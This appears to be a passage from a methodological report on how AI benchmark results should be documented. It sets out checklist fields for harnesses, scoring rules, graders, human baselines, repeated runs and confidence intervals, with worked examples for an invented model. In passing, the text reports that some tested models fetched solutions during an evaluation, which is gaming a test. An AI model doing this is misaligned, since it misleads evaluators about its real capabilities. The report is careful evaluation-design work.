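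The last of the nine fields is who ran the test and how they are related to the developer. The shared format from Batzner and colleagues labels each result as first-party, third-party or run by the person submitting the record. These labels are easy to code but omit important differences. A university group that funded its own work and a contractor hired by the developer are both third parties, though readers may trust them differently. It also matters whether the developer gave the testers special access or could approve the text before publication.

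| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | State what the model could reach and how the testers enforced any ban | "A firewall blocked every connection except the one to the model." | "We instructed the model not to look up answers." |
| Contamination | State whether the questions were public before training ended, and any check made | "The questions were public before the model's training ended, and we did not check for contamination." | "We took steps to avoid contamination." |
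| Evaluator | Name who ran the test and any payment, special access or right of review | "We are a university group; the developer paid for computing but did not review this text." | "An independent team ran the test." |

### Extra fields for agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. Testing an agent requires decisions that don't arise when a model answers a question once, and readers can rarely infer those decisions from the benchmark's name.

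A score reported only as "Terminal-Bench" could come from several different tests. For version 4.0, the benchmark's maintainers gave every task an eight-hour limit, changed the processor and memory allowances, removed 8 tasks and fixed 19. They now use the first digit of the version number to signal changes that make new runs necessary. Even the full version number doesn't specify every setting. The maintainers mention that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran into its cap on output length, and that they hadn't switched on a setting that might have helped. Another tester could switch it on and still truthfully report a score on version 4.0.

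The field for task limits covers the number of steps or hours allowed per task and what happened to unfinished work. For instance, when an attempt hits a limit, Liu and Han score whatever the agent has produced by then, but they exclude attempts lost to technical faults. Excluding the timed-out attempts as well would have raised the scores, since most of them failed.

An evaluation plan records what the testers decided before they saw results, such as the tasks, the harness and the number of runs. Readers need it because a team that tries six configurations and publishes the best one will tend to report an inflated score. Changes of plan are acceptable if the source discloses them. Liu and Han, for example, disclose that they first set out to show that harnesses differ by less than 10 points, then tightened this to 5 points after one large set of runs.

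The stopping rule determines when an attempt ends. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the later submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it was not. A person using the model on a real problem seldom has anyone to confirm which answer is right, so readers should know whether the model received this feedback during the test.

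Human help includes hints, approvals and restarts. If a tester answers an agent's question or helps it when it is stuck, the score partly reflects the tester's ability. Zhang and colleagues want sources to list the points where a person had to approve an action. If another model simulates a person, the source should name that model. The customer-service study above disclosed that its simulated customer was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also one of the models tested.

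| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task limits | Give the limit per task and the treatment of unfinished work | "Each task had a cap of 100 steps, and we scored unfinished work as it stood." | "Each task had a reasonable limit." |
| Evaluation plan | State what the testers fixed in advance and what they changed | "We fixed the tasks, harness and three runs in advance, and later dropped two broken tasks." | "We followed our usual protocol." |
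| Stopping rule | State what ended an attempt, the number of submissions and any feedback | "An attempt ended when the model submitted an answer; it had one submission and no feedback." | "The model worked until it finished." |
| Human help | Describe any human or simulated human involvement | "Nobody intervened, except to restart four attempts after server failures." | "The agent worked autonomously." |

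### Descriptions, configuration files and logs

A checklist can ask testers to describe the test conditions in words. It can also ask for the configuration file, which contains the settings they gave the software, or for the log, which is the software's record of what happened.

A description is easy to write, a coder can score it in minutes, and a hospital manager or an official can read it. But testers mention only the conditions they think of, and they may misremember those. Few people would have thought to mention whether a harness asks a model to continue after a cut-off response, yet that detail probably lowered one model's score by several points.

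Configuration files are more exact and let others repeat the test, but they can mislead. In Liu and Han's experiments, Claude Code requested extra-high reasoning effort from the Qwen models, but the software serving those models ignored the request. The models used extra-high effort anyway because it was the default, so a reader of the file would have wrongly attributed the effort level to the request. Files can also omit settings that matter. None of the three harnesses sent any sampling settings, so the provider determined the temperature.

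Logs record what happened, and Liu and Han needed them to discover that models were fetching solutions. But logs are long, and publishing them carries the same risks as publishing transcripts. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs with the model version, provider, settings and an identifier for the exact code.

A scoring checklist should probably require the description and treat files and logs as a separate field. Otherwise a team could earn every point by uploading a thousand lines of settings in which few readers would find the facts they need. Liu and Han put the main settings for each harness in a table, which they checked against the configuration files and logs, and they also publish job files with the passwords removed. Batzner and colleagues offer a compromise, a short machine-readable record that lists unknown settings as missing instead of giving them default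 values.

### The minimum set and the fuller set

The minimum set is the nine general requirements in the tables, plus the four for agents where they apply. Meeting them requires no new experiments, and the thirteen adequate sentences total about 200 words. For a plain question-and-answer test, several fields need only a phrase such as "no tools".

The fuller set suits reports that will inform a decision about releasing or regulating a model. It adds:

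- an estimate of how the tested version differs in ability from the released one
- the time and methods that went into bypassing safeguards, with an attestation for methods too dangerous to publish
- the full text of the prompts and an account of how the testers arrived at them
- scores at several token limits, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend
- scores in a second harness, next to a repeat run in the first
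- both memory figures, the guaranteed amount and the cut-off
- the method and result of a contamination check
- the configuration file, and the terms on which outsiders can see the logs.

Some of these additions require extra tests, but a source that states it used one token limit and one harness should still get full marks for those two fields.

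## Fields for scoring rules and points of comparison

Two teams can turn identical test outputs into different scores if their scoring rules differ. Six fields cover these rules, three cover the people or models that grade answers, and three cover what the source compares the score with. The examples again use the invented model Heron 2.

### From outputs to a score

A source should give the number of questions or tasks in the test. If the testers used only part of a larger set, readers also need to know the size of that set and how the testers chose from it, since a subset of unusually hard questions would make a model look weaker than it is.

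The metric field records how answers earned points. "Accuracy" alone is too vague, because testers use several scoring methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, 20.9% gave partial credit, 17.1% used a model as a grader and 13.0% used human ratings.

Exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong if the software fails to find it in the output. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a case in which unstated assumptions about the form of an answer made scores 5.3% too low. They also found scores that were too high in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them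 if it leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

Refusals need a rule of their own. Suppose that Heron 2 takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It gets 63 right and 27 wrong, and refuses to answer 10. The same 100 outputs can yield at least four scores:

| Treatment of the 10 refusals | Calculation | Score |
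|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63 / 100 | 63% |
| Give each a quarter of a point, the average return on a blind guess | 65.5 / 100 | 65.5% |
| Leave them out | 63 / 90 | 70% |
| Count them as correct | 73 / 100 | 73% |

Counting refusals as wrong makes sense for a buyer, who gets no use from them. Leaving them out comes closer to measuring what the model knows, but assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the others. Counting them as correct suits a test of whether a model declines dangerous requests. The field should require the scoring rule and the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, so that readers can calculate whichever score they need.

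OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that the release candidates consistently refused the operational planning steps in a set of questions about biological threats. Versions trained not to refuse scored above 20% in every category. A reader who saw only the release candidates' results could wrongly conclude that the models lacked the knowledge to answer.

Testers sometimes drop questions, often for good reason. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in the computer-use benchmark OSWorld no longer worked because websites had changed. The broken tasks lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points, so a team that removed them would report a much higher score than a team that counted them as failures. Readers should learn whether the team chose its exclusions before or after it saw the scores, because a team that decides afterwards can choose exclusions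 that improve its results.

Finally, testers combine results from several tasks and often from several attempts. In cybersecurity tests by the outside firm Pattern Labs, which OpenAI summarises in the same card, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its overall score is 64% if every challenge counts equally and 46% if the three difficulty levels are averaged. In OpenAI's own hacking exercises, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges when it had 12 attempts at each, so someone who tries once should expect a lower success rate.

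| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Give the number used, the number in the full test and the method of choosing any subset | "We used 200 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions, which we drew at random." | "We used a representative subset." |
| Answer format | Describe the format and how it differs from other versions of the test | "The model picked one option out of five; the published version asks for every correct option and is harder." | "The questions were multiple-choice." |
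| Metric | State what earned a point, including any partial credit | "An answer had to match the key exactly, apart from units, and there was no partial credit." | "We measured accuracy." |
| Refusals and unusable answers | Give the number of each and their treatment | "The model refused 10 of 100 questions and gave 2 unreadable answers; we counted all 12 as wrong." | "We handled refusals appropriately." |
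| Exclusions | Give the number, the reason and the timing | "We dropped two tasks with dead links before we saw any scores." | "We removed problematic tasks." |
| Aggregation | State how attempts and tasks became one score | "We averaged four attempts at each task and weighted all tasks equally." | "We report the overall score." |

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio created the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory work. For its April 2025 card, OpenAI ran 350 of SecureBio's questions in the "single select multiple choice" setting. Its new model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology.

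Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare this result with a later one from SecureBio's own testing. In SecureBio's recommended format, which requires a model to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Questions that ask a model to pick every correct option are much harder than questions that ask for a single answer. The model must judge every option, not just recognise one correct answer, and it gets no point if it misjudges any of them. A blind guess is also less likely to succeed. With five options, the chance is 1 in 31, compared with 1 in 5 when the model picks a single answer.

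Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning a better model can no longer score higher on it. This is plausible but uncertain, since 59% appears to leave plenty of room for improvement. The early version that OpenAI used also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

The answer-format field should require a comparison with other versions of the test as well as the name of the format. OpenAI named the format and would have earned the point on a checklist that required only the name, but few readers would have known that a harder version was possible or that it might separate the two models. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, comes close to requiring this comparison, since it requires developers to disclose and justify departures from the test designer's recommended method. OpenAI could not have met that requirement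 here, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out. Coders should judge a source by what was public on its release date.

In its own report on a pre-release model, SecureBio defines the format by saying that the model "must select all correct answers". A phrase that short, plus a note that other scores come from an easier version, would earn full marks.

Changes to existing tests are common. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review reused at least some data from earlier ones. They recommend that researchers explain such changes and compare scores on the old and new versions.

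Coders can disagree about whether an explanation is good enough. McCaslin and colleagues cited OpenAI's conversion of ProtocolQA to open-ended questions, reported in the same card, as an example of poor documentation. Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for flagging that change very clearly, although all three of them also worked on STREAM. Both views have some basis, because OpenAI gives its reasons and the number of questions it converted (108) but doesn't identify who or what graded the short answers. With separate fields for format and graders, coders could credit OpenAI for explaining the format change and mark it down for omitting the graders.

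### Human graders

Somebody has to judge answers that run to a paragraph or more. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked what 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences reported about the people who graded long texts. Of these papers, 77% gave the number of graders and about half gave the graders' instructions. Only 46% reported how well the graders agreed, and about 30% explained how the researchers settled disagreements. Mei, Hsu and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so the share of adequate descriptions is probably lower.

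McCaslin and colleagues require reports to give graders' specific qualifications and any institutional affiliation. Calling a grader an "expert" is not enough, because a chemist may be a poor judge of a virology protocol. They also want reports to state whether graders could tell where an answer came from. This matters most when researchers grade their own system's work, which Mei and colleagues found in 13% of the papers that gave any details about graders' backgrounds.

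The rule for settling disagreements between graders affects the score. If two graders accept an answer and a third rejects it, a majority vote gives it a full point, averaging gives it two-thirds of a point, and a rule that drops disputed answers removes it from the test.

Agreement between graders helps a reader decide how much to trust small differences between models. A source that reports it as a plain percentage earns the point. Agreement does not prove that the grading was good. Mei and colleagues point out that low agreement may come from unclear instructions or from a question on which reasonable people differ.

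### Model graders

Model graders are cheaper and faster than people, but two of them can give the same work very different marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which covers several graders and public collections of student essays, found a gap of up to 219 points out of 1,000 between two models' scores for the same essays. Both models correlated equally well with human scores. A high correlation means that a grader ranks essays roughly as people do, but it can still be far too harsh or too lenient.

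The grader's exact version matters too. In the same study, upgrading the grader within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and a provider withdrew access to another version before the work was finished. McCaslin and colleagues add that graders tend to favour models from their own family, which readers can allow for only if they know which model did the grading.

The number of grading passes is worth reporting, but more passes don't correct a grader's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated passes made scores steadier but not more accurate. If a grader is 50 points too harsh, the average of ten passes will still be about 50 points too low.

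Readers need the grader's prompt because it contains the grading rules, sometimes including the rule for refusals. The prompts in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) include an instruction to label refusals separately from wrong answers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) prints the whole prompt for grading Thai bar exam essays and reports that each grader ran once at a temperature of zero.

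Validating a grader means comparing its marks with people's marks. A good description of the grader can be short. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gives the grader's dated version (GPT-5.1 of November 13, 2025), temperature, output limit and validation results in two sentences. A clinician with at least five years' experience checked each grading task. At least 95% of the items the grader flagged were flagged correctly, and it flagged at least 96% of the items it should have.

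OpenAI gives much less detail about the grader for its biological threat questions. It used o1-preview as the grader and checked the model's agreement with "a trusted biosecurity expert", but it doesn't report how many answers were checked or how closely the two agreed. It also adjusted the grader in response to the expert's feedback. If the expert then checked the same answers again, the agreement would look better than it would on new ones.

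Testers should validate the labels that produce the published score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that its grading software combines several decisions into each final label and could combine mostly correct decisions in the wrong way. Small errors also add up. If a label depends on five independent decisions that are each right 95% of the time, all five will be right only about 77% of the time.

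A source should describe the sample of answers used to validate a model grader, because an overall agreement figure can hide lower agreement for some types of prompt or some languages. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five styles of prompt. Their agreement with the model graders was lowest for "covert" prompts. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers on multilingual evaluation and warns against trusting a grader in languages where nobody has checked it.

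Graders can also fail to return a usable mark. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 returned valid judgments on 99.50% of the 21,600 responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.47%. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore left 979 responses unmarked, and the score on the full set could vary by about 4.5 points depending on what those responses contained.

| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Give their number, qualifications, instructions and agreement, and the rule for disagreements | "Two virologists graded each answer with the rubric below, without knowing its source; they agreed on 91%, and a third decided the rest." | "Experts graded the answers." |
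| Model grader | Give the exact version, the prompt, the number of passes and any missing marks | "Heron 1-0620 graded each answer once with the prompt below and returned a mark for all 200." | "We used an automated grader." |
| Grader validation | Give the sample and the level of agreement with people, or state that nobody checked | "On 150 random answers, the grader's mark matched a biologist's 93% of the time." | "An expert validated the grader." |

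### Human baselines

A score of 60% could be alarming or trivial, depending on how well people do on the same test. In its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors, but not how any of them compared with people.

Reed and colleagues added published human expert scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. For a reader worried about misuse, this is very different from a modest gain over the last model, because scores clearly below expert level can help rule out a dangerous capability and these could not.

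Reed and colleagues disclose that the repaired chart has its own flaw, an unequal comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts took a harder version that required them to pick every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one, which favors the model. Outsiders can look up human scores, but they can't make the two tests match afterwards, so the developer should supply the baseline and explain any differences between the tests.

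The field should also cover who the human participants were and the conditions they worked under. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the time they had, the resources they could use and their incentives to do well. Experts who rush through a test without pay or internet access will probably score below their real ability, which makes the model look more capable by comparison.

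The choice of human score can reverse the conclusion even when the data are good. OpenAI reports that none of its o3 and o4-mini models beat the experts' consensus score of 80% on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. But all the models on its chart except o3-mini beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI used the consensus and the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, and for the virology test it used an average. A source that claims "expert-level" performance should state which human score it used.

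Only 32.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with a human baseline. Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to omit one, such as prohibitive cost or models that already far outperform people. McCaslin and colleagues accept such an explanation if the source offers another point of comparison.

### Other models and thresholds

The usual alternative is another model's score, which helps only if both models were tested under similar conditions. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, an earlier card for the same model, lists competing models' scores from a mixture of set-ups. Where a competing model had two scores on one test, the higher came from a majority vote over 64 answers for the Grok models and from extra parallel computing for Anthropic's. Some other scores came from leaderboards. Google discloses all this, so the card should get the point even though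 the comparison is rough.

Comparisons with a company's own earlier models can also mislead. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* states that its results aren't directly comparable with those in previous Gemini cards because Google updates its evaluations. The card has a separate column for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives readers a better comparison than the old card would. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that readers who rely on comparisons with other models may not notice that a series has become dangerous if each new model is only slightly better than the last.

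A threshold is a score that would change the testers' conclusion. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would call for more tests. The timing matters because a developer that has already seen a score of 62% can set the threshold at 65% and report the result as evidence that the model lacks those skills. Coders can't verify when a developer set its threshold, but its account is more credible if it says it sent the threshold to a named outside body before testing.

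Developers differ in how they report thresholds. OpenAI compares its hacking results with thresholds from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, but doesn't give the numbers alongside the results. Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks. They would also like developers to explain how results from several tests would combine to change the overall judgment.

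The threshold field should apply only to sources that draw a conclusion about risk or fitness for use. A leaderboard that only lists scores draws no such conclusion, so it should not lose a point for omitting the threshold.

| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Give the sample, time, resources, score and any difference from the model's test, or explain why there is no baseline | "Twelve paid biologists with doctorates took the same test in the same format, with internet access and 30 minutes per question; their mean score was 48%." | "The model performs at expert level." |
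| Other models | State whether the testers reran the other models or copied their scores, and any difference in conditions | "We reran Heron 1 with the same prompt and limits; the other scores come from developers' reports and may reflect different settings." | "Heron 2 outperforms earlier models." |
| Threshold | Give the score that would have changed the conclusion and when the testers set it | "Before testing, we told a government institute that a score above 60% would lead us to delay release." | "The score was below our level of concern." |

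## Fields for run counts and uncertainty

A score of 83% is an estimate. If the testers repeated the evaluation, or asked other questions of the same kind, they would probably get a different number. To judge how different it might be, a reader needs to know how much testing produced the score, what kind of average it is and what its margin of error covers.

### Four counts

"We collected 500 answers from Heron 2" could describe 500 questions asked once, 100 questions asked five times or 50 questions asked ten times. Sources should therefore report four numbers separately:

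- test items, the distinct questions or tasks
- attempts per item, the tries the model gets at each item within one run
- complete runs, the passes through the whole set that count towards the score
- discarded or repeated runs, the passes that testers started but left out or did again.

The number of runs matters because identical set-ups give different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the gap. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the run that searched the directory fixed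 the bug.

Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work with business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 and 0.70 in its first and third runs, so which model looks better depends on the run.

Discarded runs matter because testers can choose which runs to keep. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study averaged 23.9% over ten runs, and its best run scored 26.4%. A team that published only the best run would report a score 2.5 points above the average and could still truthfully describe that run as complete. Testers can have good reasons to discard a run, such as a server failure, so the field should record how many runs were discarded and why.

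### Average, best of N and pass at k

The average score is the share of all attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of items that a model would solve at least once in k attempts. Best of N means testers collect N answers to each item and count only the best.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent. Its average score is 30%. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so its pass@5 is about 83%.

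Best of five is also 83% if the testers use the answer key to pick the best answer. If another model picks without seeing the key, the score will usually be lower because that model will sometimes pick a wrong answer. "Best of five" can also mean the highest score among five complete runs, which would typically be about 35% on a test of 100 such tasks. The phrase therefore needs an explanation wherever it appears.

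Readers can't work out pass@5 from the average success rate, because pass@5 depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. The table compares two models with the same average.

| Statistic | Model with a 30% chance on every task | Model that always solves 30% of tasks and never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 30% | 30% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 83% | 30% |
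| Five successes in five attempts | 0.2% | 30% |

Real agents fall in between. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study had an average of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, and it would solve an estimated 15.5% of tasks five times out of five. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass@5 would have been 88%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency score that captures the same difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first model in the table would get 0.16 and the second a perfect 1.

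The value of k can also differ from the number of attempts. If a model makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. A task that a model solved once in ten attempts adds 0.5 to the total for pass@5, since half of the possible groups of five include the success. Ten attempts give a steadier estimate of pass@5 than five, so a source should report both m and k.

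A comparison is hard to interpret when the statistic changes along with the test conditions. In an invented results table by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 52.6% over five runs, then scores 63.7% with a larger computing budget and best-of-5 sampling. The table labels both changes, but a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point rise came from the larger budget.

### An interval for one score

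When each item is simply right or wrong and the model answers it once, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. For 83 correct answers out of 100, this is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or 3.8 points. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 76% to 90%. A 95% method should produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions.

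The textbook method falls short of that on small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. It also fails completely at the extremes. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero, so its interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained. (A count of zero incidents raises the same difficulty.)

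Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval has this centre and half-width, with z = 1.96 for 95%:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 83 out of 100, the centre is 81.8% and the half-width is 7.3 points, so the interval runs from about 74% to 89%. The centre is below 83% because the formula pulls it towards 50%, most strongly when there are few items. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. The Canadian guidance from ISED gives the same range for its example of 83 out of 100, but doesn't name the method.

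ISED then gives the example of a rival model with 87 correct answers. Its Wilson interval runs from 79% to 92% and overlaps most of the first one. Overlap is only a rough guide, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is well established. An interval for the difference itself is better. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 5.0 points here. The rival's lead of 4 points then has an interval from about −6 to +14.

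If both models answered the same 100 questions, testers can compare them question by question. This usually gives a narrower interval, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. A lead of 4 in 100 is still weak evidence. The evidence is strongest if the rival got the same 83 questions right plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance that all four disagreements favoured the same model.

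*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that reports include these paired differences with their standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, which has 164 questions, as an example. For models that solve about half of the questions, a lead must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if testers compare two single runs without pairing. With pairing and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Outsiders can do the paired calculation only if the source publishes results for each question.

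### What more runs and more items can reduce

Two kinds of luck affect a score. The model's output is partly random, and the testers happened to ask these questions and not others. Miller separates them in a formula:

variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

The standard error is √((B + W/K)/n), where n is the number of items and K is the number of independent answers per item. B is the variance in the model's success rate between items, and W is the average variance within an item, which comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question. More runs reduce only the W/K term, while more items reduce the contribution of both terms.

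In Miller's worked example, a model's success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table applies these values to tests of different sizes.

| Items | Runs | Answers to collect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 points |
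| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

A single run of 400 questions gives a more precise score than any number of runs of 100. The table also shows why a source must not present ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 questions. Using n = 1,000 in the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct figure is 3.2.

Whether the choice of questions or randomness in the output adds more uncertainty depends on whether the result is a single model's score or a comparison between models. Anthropic attributed most of the uncertainty in Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench-Science to the choice of tasks. Wang studied many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that randomness in the output was typically the larger source. Wang compared models on the same questions, which cancelled out much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions.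 Extra runs are therefore most useful for paired comparisons, while a single model's score usually needs more questions.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical spread they observed on SWE-bench Verified, a team needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so an improvement detected this way might not hold on another 500 tasks of the same kind.

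### Related items

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or several translations of one problem. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten related questions give less information than ten unrelated ones.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. For every pair of items in the same group, the method multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score, divides the product by n², and adds the result to the variance. If related items tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

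Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Readers can't guess the size of the correction from the number of questions, so a source with grouped items should give the number of groups and state whether its interval accounts for the grouping. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, even clustered standard errors were too small when data were scarce.

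### Accuracy on this benchmark and on similar questions

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), names two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The two estimates may be almost the same, but their uncertainty differs because only the uncertainty for generalized accuracy includes variation from which questions the testers happened to choose.

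In the test with ten runs of 100 questions, the 95% interval for benchmark accuracy is the score plus or minus 2.5 points, because only the W part of the formula counts. For generalized accuracy, both parts count, and the interval is plus or minus 6.2 points. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

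The choice also determines which method is valid. NIST explains that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The opposite mistake, for which Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, is to report only the variation in total score between runs as the uncertainty about a model's ability. If two models each gave the same answers on every run, their scores would not vary at all. Yet a score of 52 out of 100 against 50 would still be poor evidence that one is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

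Keller and colleagues also propose a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and often gives narrower intervals. The model relies on more assumptions about the data, so a source that uses it should name it.

Most readers care about generalized accuracy because they won't be asking a model the benchmark's own questions. Benchmark accuracy is reasonable when the specific tasks matter, as with a fixed set of open mathematical problems. A checklist should accept either if the source states which one its interval describes.

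### The fields to require

The fields for the number of items and the summary statistic overlap with the earlier fields for items and aggregation, so a scoring sheet should count each only once. The adequate examples all describe the same test of Heron 2.

| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Give the number of distinct items and of any groups of related items | "The test has 100 unrelated questions." | "We collected a large number of answers." |
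| Attempts per item | Give the number within each run | "The model had one attempt at each question." | "The model had several tries." |
| Complete runs | Give the number behind the published score | "We report one complete run." | "We repeated the test for reliability." |
| Discarded or repeated runs | Give the number and the reason, or state that there were none | "We discarded an earlier run after a server failure, before scoring it." | "We excluded invalid runs." |
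| Summary statistic | Name it, with the value of N or k | "The score is the average, 83 correct out of 100." | "Heron 2 achieved 83%." |
| Interval | Give the range, the level and the method | "The 95% Wilson interval is 74% to 89%." | "The margin of error was small." |
| What the interval covers | State whether it covers randomness in the output, the choice of items or both | "The interval covers both the model's randomness and the choice of questions." | "The error bars show uncertainty." |

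A team with a single run can still fill in the last two fields, because the standard error from one run includes both kinds of luck, although it can't separate them. Readers can calculate the interval themselves from the number of items and the number of correct answers, so those counts are the most valuable fields in the table. The interval should still have its own field, because few readers will do the calculation.

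An entry such as "50% ± 3" should earn only partial credit for the interval and none for what it covers. It shows that the testers measured some kind of variation, but the figure after the sign could mean several things. For the test with ten runs of 100 questions, all of these would be correct:

| Figure after the sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ± 1.3 | Standard error, for this benchmark |
| ± 2.5 | 95% interval, for this benchmark |
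| ± 3.2 | Standard error, for similar questions |
| ± 4.1 | Standard deviation of the ten runs' scores |
| ± 6.2 | 95% interval, for similar questions |

The largest figure is almost five times the smallest. A 5-point lead over a rival would look decisive compared with the smallest figure but unconvincing compared with the largest.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS already asks authors to resolve this ambiguity. Its checklist, which appears in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), asks which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

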